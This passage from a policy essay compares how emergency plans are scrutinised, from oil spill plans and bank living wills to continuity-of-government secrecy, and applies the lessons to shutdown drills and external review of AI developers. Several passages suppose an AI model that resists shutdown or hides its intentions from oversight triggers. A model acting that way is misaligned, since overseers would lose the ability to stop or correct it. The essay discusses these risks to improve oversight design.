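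The oil industry's plans for spills in Alaska were remarkably optimistic. In one calculation, 4,000 barrels of oil enter the water, and 1,400 of them evaporate, weather or disperse. Skimmers collect another 1,000, and crews recover 1,500 of the 1,600 that reach the shore. The total recovered is 2,500 barrels, or 62.5% of the oil. Clarke, who would count 20% as a success, wrote in 2010 that no response to a spill on open water had recovered that much.

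The planners got these figures by assuming that methods that can clean up small spills in sheltered water would also work on a huge spill at sea. Guillén describes a similar habit among electricity companies, which based their plans for nuclear accidents on what had worked after storms and floods. The planners may sincerely believe in the result, because each step resembles something they have done before.

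Some planners know that they could do little about a large oil spill. Clarke told Grist (2010) that after he gave a talk on the subject, a man from the conference quietly agreed with him and said, "We kind of have to pretend that we can do something about it." If an oil company admitted this, it would give its opponents a reason to stop it from drilling.

Clarke argues that fantasy documents exist to reassure outsiders. Publishing a plan gives an AI company a larger audience to reassure and perhaps a stronger reason to exaggerate. But BP wrote its plan for a regulator rather than the public, so secrecy doesn't solve the problem either. A company will be tempted to exaggerate whenever it needs approval from someone who won't check its claims.

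Guillén criticises Clarke for not deciding whether fantasy documents are merely useless or make disasters more likely. Guillén suspects that managers who believe in the plan become less careful. If so, publishing it could make outsiders less careful too, like the hospital that goes without a backup because it trusts Larkfield's promise.

Some industries plan better. Clarke thinks chemical companies generally do a good job and airlines are excellent. Airline staff can report hazards without fear of punishment, and the regulators pay attention. He also repeats Perrow's suggestion that aviation is safe partly because powerful people fly often.

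### What makes scrutiny work

| Plan | Who read it with something to lose | Who could reject it | How anyone tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoreham's evacuation | Suffolk County | The NRC, while the county could refuse to help | Graded rehearsals in 1986 and 1988 |
| Britain's 2011 pandemic strategy | Everyone in Britain, though nobody outside government had a formal part in reviewing it | The government that wrote it | Cygnus, whose results stayed private |
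| BP's oil spill plan | Hardly anyone outside the industry and its regulator | The regulator, which approved it | No test revealed the missing capacity before the disaster |

Shoreham's plan received by far the toughest scrutiny, partly because outsiders could read it. In addition, the county's residents would have had to live with the result, the county's objections had consequences, and LILCO had to demonstrate the plan in front of examiners. British voters had as much at stake as the people of Long Island, but they could not make the government act on a bad strategy except by voting it out of office. BP's regulator could have rejected the company's plan but did not test its claims.

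People with a stake in a plan are good at spotting its false assumptions. In the early 1980s, the US Postal Service's plan for operating after a nuclear war specified who would replace whom and how the mail would travel. Guillén recounts that members of Congress asked who would be left to write or read letters. They needed no expertise to see this problem, but they could not have learned from the plan whether the trucks would start.

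The reader also needs some power over the company, though not necessarily a veto. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress set up citizens' councils in two parts of Alaska to help plan for spills. The Oil Spill Commission proposed a similar council for the Gulf, with members from fishing and tourism. Companies would have to give the council access to their records, and anyone who declined its advice would have to explain why in writing. A council like this could not have blocked Shoreham for seven years, but BP would have had to answer if a member asked how it planned to stop a leak a mile underwater.

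A test is more informative if the company can't prepare for it. BSEE, the offshore safety agency set up after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, requires companies to test their staff and equipment over a three-year cycle and also holds unannounced drills. The Interior Department's Office of Inspector General found that the agency had made significant progress but its exercises still had weaknesses. If a regulator runs poor drills, they may reassure the public without showing whether the company's plan would work.

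### What AI developers could rehearse

OpenAI's preparedness exercises may not include a real shutdown. Talking through an emergency can reveal that two managers each think the other is in charge, but only a real shutdown can reveal that it takes 50 minutes when the plan allows 10. AI developers can run real tests more easily than nuclear plants can. A county can't evacuate its residents every week, but Larkfield could shut down its model in one data centre every Monday while the others handle the work.

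It would need to do this often. If the shutdown failed one time in ten, Larkfield would still have about a 35% chance of getting through ten drills without a failure (0.9¹⁰). To rule out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence, it would need 59 successful drills in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A nuclear plant that held one exercise every two years would need more than a century to complete that many. Larkfield could do it in 14 months, but the result would apply to a real emergency only if the drills were similar enough to each other and to that emergency.

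Larkfield's most useful drill would include customers. It could ask three hospitals to work from the previous model for an hour while doctors stand by to take over. The hospitals would be readers of the plan with a stake in whether it works, and they could refuse to renew their contracts if the fallback failed. Larkfield should agree with them beforehand on what counts as a pass, so that neither side can change the standard afterwards. An outside examiner could choose the date and grade the drill.

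Once it had repaired any fault that an attacker could use, Larkfield could publish something like this, with invented results:

| Promise | Required result | Result in the drill | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deputy takes over if the head of safety doesn't answer | Within 10 minutes | 8 minutes | Nothing |
| Larkfield warns the government | Within one hour | 95 minutes, because nobody could open the safe | Larkfield moves the numbers and repeats the test within 30 days |
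| Hospitals switch to the previous model | All three within two hours | Two of the three | The third hospital keeps its own backup until it passes |

A table like this is harder to fake than a paragraph about commitment to safety, and outsiders can use it to ask about a specific repair a month later.

Single-company drills would miss problems that arise when several companies' plans depend on the same resource. The five oil companies each planned to use the same dispersant, which was tolerable as long as only one had a spill. AI developers are more likely to need help simultaneously, because rival models may share a fault. If five developers each plan to send their hospitals to the same supplier, which has room for 60, each plan may look sound in its own drill even though the supplier could run out of room when all five developers need it at once.

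Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes that a public authority write emergency scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies and operators of critical infrastructure would each tell the authority what they would do, what would trigger it and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the answers for gaps and overlaps, and would revise the scenarios after drills and real incidents. The scenarios could be public while access to the answers remained restricted. Companies might also put up money that they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met.

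The power to reject a plan is harder to arrange. A government could bar a developer from releasing a model until the developer passed a shutdown drill, as the NRC did with reactors. To avoid another Shoreham, the government should publish the pass mark before the developer spends billions on training, and should not let reviewers fail a plan merely because they oppose AI. It also needs enough technical staff to notice when five companies submit the same document.

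Even a demanding drill would show little about whether Larkfield could stop a model that resists, because it would be practising on one that lets itself be switched off. Clarke would recognise the problem, since collecting oil in a harbour shows little about collecting it in the open sea. Larkfield could reduce the gap by having a team play the hostile model and try to prevent the shutdown. Its published results should state which kind of emergency it has rehearsed, so that nobody takes 59 successful shutdowns of a cooperative model as proof that it could stop one that resists.

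## Is it enough to show the plan to a few trusted bodies?

An outside examiner could read Larkfield's whole plan and grade its drills without publishing anything. If a few trusted readers can find the faults and make the company fix them, the public might not need to see much of the plan. Governments have shown some of their emergency plans only to small groups since the Cold War, and the largest American banks have filed partly confidential plans since 2012.

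### Plans for keeping a government running

In the late 1950s the US government began building a bunker where Congress could keep working after a nuclear attack. It lay under the Greenbrier, a resort hotel in West Virginia about 250 miles from Washington, and had beds for about 1,100 people. Staff who posed as the hotel's television repairmen kept it ready for 30 years. The bunker would not have survived a direct hit, so it could protect Congress only while the Soviet Union did not know where it was. In May 1992 the journalist Ted Gup revealed its location in the *Washington Post*, and the government gave it up.

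The bunker had to be secret to work, but secrecy also protected a doubtful plan from criticism. Only a few congressional leaders knew about it, although it was meant for every member. A missile could reach Washington in about half an hour, while the journey to the hotel took hours. Members would also have had to leave their families behind. Tip O'Neill, a former Speaker of the House, told Gup that he lost interest in the bunker when he learned his wife couldn't come. Many other members might have had the same reaction if they had been asked about the plan.

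NSPD-51, a 2007 directive on continuity of government, looks much like a public outline with a confidential annex. The White House published the main text, which requires agencies to resume their essential work within 12 hours of activating their emergency plans, but classified most of the annexes. Peter DeFazio, a member of the House Homeland Security Committee, asked to read them, and the White House refused. He said in a statement reproduced by Free Press that if the administration had a plan, "they should share it with the Congress". After that refusal, senior members of the committee also asked, including Christopher Carney, who chaired one of its subcommittees. CounterPunch (2008) reports that the White House denied their requests too.

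Both chambers of Congress have security offices and procedures for giving staff access to classified material, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), so a lack of safe storage doesn't explain the refusal.

Too much secrecy can also keep a plan from the people who have to carry it out. The Senate Appropriations Committee made this complaint in June 2008 about classified presidential directives on homemade bombs and cybersecurity, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Larkfield would have the same problem if its night-shift engineers couldn't read the annex.

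Since the Eisenhower administration, officials have also kept a set of draft orders for the president to sign in an emergency. No administration has published them, and Congress has apparently never seen them. Other government records show that early drafts would have let the president detain people considered dangerous and suspend their right to challenge the detention in court. A bill introduced in 2020 would have required presidents to share the drafts with congressional committees, but Congress did not pass it.

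The case for secrecy is much weaker for these orders than it was for the Greenbrier. An enemy who knows where a bunker is can attack it, but gains little from reading a claim about the president's legal powers, and legislatures are supposed to examine such claims. A developer could similarly misuse a confidential annex to keep its legal claims from being examined. Suppose Larkfield believes its contracts let it cut off a hospital without notice. Publishing that belief would not help an attacker, and the hospital's lawyers would want to dispute it before an emergency.

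### Banks' plans for their own collapse

After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress required the largest US banks to write plans, often called living wills, for going through bankruptcy in an orderly way. Each bank files its plan with two regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Anyone can read the public section, which describes the bank and outlines its strategy, but only the regulators see the rest. If both regulators find that a plan is not credible and the bank doesn't fix it, they can restrict the bank's growth or make it hold more capital, and they can eventually force it to sell parts of its business.

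In April 2016 the regulators jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight banks they considered most important to the financial system: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. Each regulator also rejected one plan that the other accepted, so only Citigroup's satisfied both.

Many of the faults were in details the public could not have checked. JPMorgan Chase, for example, had counted partly on cash held abroad, which foreign regulators might not release in a crisis. The banks had until October to respond. Depending on the bank, they had to estimate more carefully how much cash each subsidiary would need, set triggers that would make the board act in time, simplify their legal structures or make sure that shared services kept running. Four of the five succeeded. The fifth, Wells Fargo, was barred in December from setting up new foreign banking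 units or buying non-bank companies. The regulators lifted the restrictions in April 2017 after it fixed the remaining faults.

This confidential review achieved most of what advocates expect from publication. The regulators could read everything and punish a bank for a bad plan. They also published the framework they had used to judge the plans, and the letters in which they told each bank what was wrong with its plan. Customers and investors could learn that a bank's plan had failed the review without seeing the plan's details.

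The bank failures of 2023 showed that a government may not follow its own plan. None of the eight banks failed that year, so nobody tested their living wills. Silicon Valley Bank, which did fail, had filed its first plan, under a separate FDIC rule, only about three months earlier. The FDIC could not sell the bank over the first weekend, and the government guaranteed all its deposits, including those far above the published insurance limit. In 2024 the FDIC changed its rule to require large banks to show they could quickly give potential buyers the information they needed, though it has since waived some of the new requirements.

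A week after the Silicon Valley Bank guarantee, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over its rival Credit Suisse instead of using the plan they had ready for winding it down. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said following the plan would have been legal but would have caused considerable economic damage.

Both governments may have made the right choice. But a reviewer who approves Larkfield's plan should also ask whether anyone would dare to carry it out. Officials who have privately agreed that the model should be shut down after two hours might beg Larkfield to keep it running once they see which hospitals depend on it.

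### What four AI companies let METR see

No regulator has comparable powers over AI developers' emergency plans. The closest arrangement is voluntary outside review, such as the one described in METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. That review did not cover the contingency plans of the four companies that took part, but a review of those plans could use similar terms.

According to METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), the four companies agreed to let METR examine their models, and gave it technical access and non-public information about what the models could do and how the companies controlled them. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report of more than 300 pages about all four.

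*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companies could make redactions but had no right to approve publication. The public report also left out some context without telling readers about each omission. Readers who found a passage with little detail therefore could not tell whether METR had little evidence or had removed it.

METR says in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it access to their models and free usage. Refusing payment makes it harder for a company to buy a favourable result, but a company that dislikes METR's conclusions can still deny it access in future. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that independent evaluation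 relies on the goodwill of a few companies.

In the autumn, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and told readers much more about the redactions. Anthropic could again redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers could see how much they were missing, but they still had to trust METR's interpretation of it.

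METR has used private access to disagree with a company in public. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from its models automating research was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reviewer of Larkfield's plan could similarly question whether an alarm should have counted as severity 4.

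### A committee asks for the missing evidence

On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons' business and trade committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report on its research. Pip White, who runs the company's British and Irish business, refused a week later. White (2026) said the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

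Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but said Anthropic could still give his committee a confidential copy. He asked for one by 11 December.

Byrne's position resembles DeFazio's. Each man sat on a committee that was supposed to scrutinise the risk and was willing to read in confidence, but the organisation being scrutinised refused. Anthropic could reasonably ask how the committee would protect the report, but White doesn't raise the question in the letter. The company had already chosen METR as a reader, which let it answer a public demand for scrutiny while refusing the committee.

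In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives two reasons for preferring chosen reviewers: some safety information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them share evidence and conclusions. In October the company began giving a METR team access like an employee's. It had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The risk of helping malicious actors would justify a confidential annex. Withholding commercially sensitive information protects Anthropic's lead, though slowing rivals down could also benefit the public if they are less careful.

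### The proposal for independent audits

Brundage, Dreksler and a large group of colleagues proposed a more formal system in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). They argue that publication alone can't justify trust in a developer, because many details should stay confidential and it takes an expert to interpret them. They want auditors to check companies' claims against non-public records, including how the company makes decisions about safety. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full version.

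The proposal has four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor relies on what the company says:

| Level | What the proposal says | What it might mean for Larkfield's plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best current practice, and a baseline for all frontier AI | The auditor reads the plan and accepts Larkfield's account of its drills |
| 2 | More private information and a view of the whole company, as a near-term goal for the leading developers | The auditor also checks the drill records and questions the night shift |
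| 3 | Auditors take fewer assumptions for granted, but this isn't feasible yet | The auditor independently tests the shutdown equipment |
| 4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception, but this isn't feasible yet | The auditor can show that Larkfield hasn't faked the records or hidden a second copy of the model |

A published conclusion should also lapse when the facts behind it change. If an auditor approved Larkfield's fallback for hospitals and Larkfield then retired the older model, the approval would no longer count. This would be better than a yearly audit, which could leave hospitals relying on an outdated report for months.

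In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that auditing is the wrong place to start, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify and no settled methods exist for measuring the risk. She wants investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

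Her objection applies only to parts of a contingency plan. An auditor can already time a phone call to the government or check whether a deputy takes over after 10 minutes. But nobody has a reliable way to certify that a trigger would catch a model hiding its intentions. An auditor who approved the procedures and the trigger in the same statement would give the public false confidence in the trigger.

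### Sharing, reporting and responding

A developer also has to decide what to tell its rivals and the government. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is an ongoing exchange that depends on trust and usually happens before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after an event that meets a set definition. Incident response means containing the damage, often within hours and with incomplete facts.

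Suppose Larkfield discovers a fault that other developers' models may also have. Telling those developers is information sharing. If the fault then causes a serious incident, Larkfield reports the incident to the state, and its engineers respond by slowing the model. The other developers need the technical details of the fault, the state needs to know what happened, and the engineers need the whole plan.

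In March 2025 the forum's members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement to share information in confidence. The information must concern a vulnerability, a threat or a dangerous capability, and members can use it only for safety and security, which includes improving their plans for responding to incidents. The forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies. Cotra is less optimistic about private exchanges between laboratories, which she says people have tried and found very difficult.

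The agreement doesn't obviously cover the information that would make rivals willing to stop together, because a commitment such as "We will pause training if this alarm sounds" is not a vulnerability, a threat or a capability. Even if the agreement did cover it, a company outside the forum, such as xAI or a Chinese developer, would not receive it. Small developers also can't copy a good plan that circulates only among six large ones.

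Two of the forum's recommendations could also weaken accountability. It advises governments that sharing information with other companies should not trigger a duty to report it to officials, because companies would share less if it did. This is sensible for a minor fault, but rivals could learn of a serious one well before officials do. The forum also wants reporting deadlines to allow time for thorough analysis. A rule could require a short warning within hours and a full report after the investigation, to avoid another notice as late as OpenAI's to Australia.

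### When private review can replace publication

Confidential review can replace publication of a particular passage if the reviewers can see everything relevant, make the company correct its mistakes and tell the public what they concluded. They also need to be independent of the company, and somebody has to test whether the plan works. The existing arrangements meet these conditions to very different degrees:

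| Condition | Bank regulators in 2016 | METR at Anthropic in 2026 | Illinois auditors from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees everything relevant | Yes, by law | Broad access, by agreement | The unredacted text of what the company publishes |
| Can force changes | Yes | No | No |
| Tells the public its conclusion | Yes, with reasons | Yes, without most of the key evidence | Through a summary and a redacted report |
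| Company can't choose the reviewer | Yes | No | No |
| Tests whether the plan works | Mostly on paper | Outside the scope of the review | No |

Confidential reports to the state under SB 53, or to the federal government under the proposed Kill Switch Act, would not meet these conditions by themselves. Officials would learn about incidents and risks, but no one would have to approve a plan.

Access needs to include a right to follow up unexpected findings. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, they could not question the model involved or directly examine some of the data. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators receive whatever they ask for unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse. They also want detailed public reports at least every three months. The company would have a narrow right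 to redact these reports, and each report would state whether its conclusions depend on the redacted material. Serious concerns that the company didn't resolve would go to its board and, as the system matures, to the government.

It is harder to make reviewers independent while companies choose them. In September 2026, California passed a law that lets organisations earn official recognition as AI evaluators, but it doesn't require developers to use them. Kalkar and colleagues want to separate the people who pay from the people who evaluate. A government could, for example, collect a fee from every large developer and assign the reviewers itself.

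The public also needs some way to tell strict reviewers from lenient ones. Suppose that half of all contingency plans are sound. A strict reviewer passes 90% of the sound plans and 20% of the unsound ones, while a lenient reviewer passes 95% and 80%. A plan that the strict reviewer passes has about an 82% chance of being sound. If the lenient reviewer passes it, the chance is about 54%, only slightly above the 50% chance before the review. Someone who thinks the reviewer is equally likely to be either kind should put the chance at about 65%.

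Publishing every verdict would help people tell whether a reviewer is lenient or strict. Under the same assumptions, the lenient reviewer would be about 100 times more likely than the strict one to pass ten plans in a row. The banks' regulators earned some credibility by rejecting five plans, and METR earned some by publicly disagreeing with Anthropic. But a reviewer can also build a reputation for toughness by failing good plans, so a second body should sometimes repeat the review with the same access.

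Every additional reader also increases the risk of a leak. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March, and in May tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. It believes the attackers saw no sensitive information in either case. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved can see details of an unreleased model, and they refer to the model by codename. If each organisation holding Larkfield's annex had a 2% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with five organisations and 33% with twenty. Larkfield should therefore let most reviewers read the annex on its premises and give the other developers only the parts they need.

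### What people outside the circle still lack

An auditor's approval doesn't give a hospital the facts it needs to prepare for a shutdown. An auditor who published those facts would in effect be publishing part of the plan.

Private review also can't settle whether a plan is fair. Auditors can confirm that Larkfield would move hospitals to the previous model in time, but they have no special authority to decide that hospitals should come before airlines. An airline can object to that choice before an emergency only if it knows about it.
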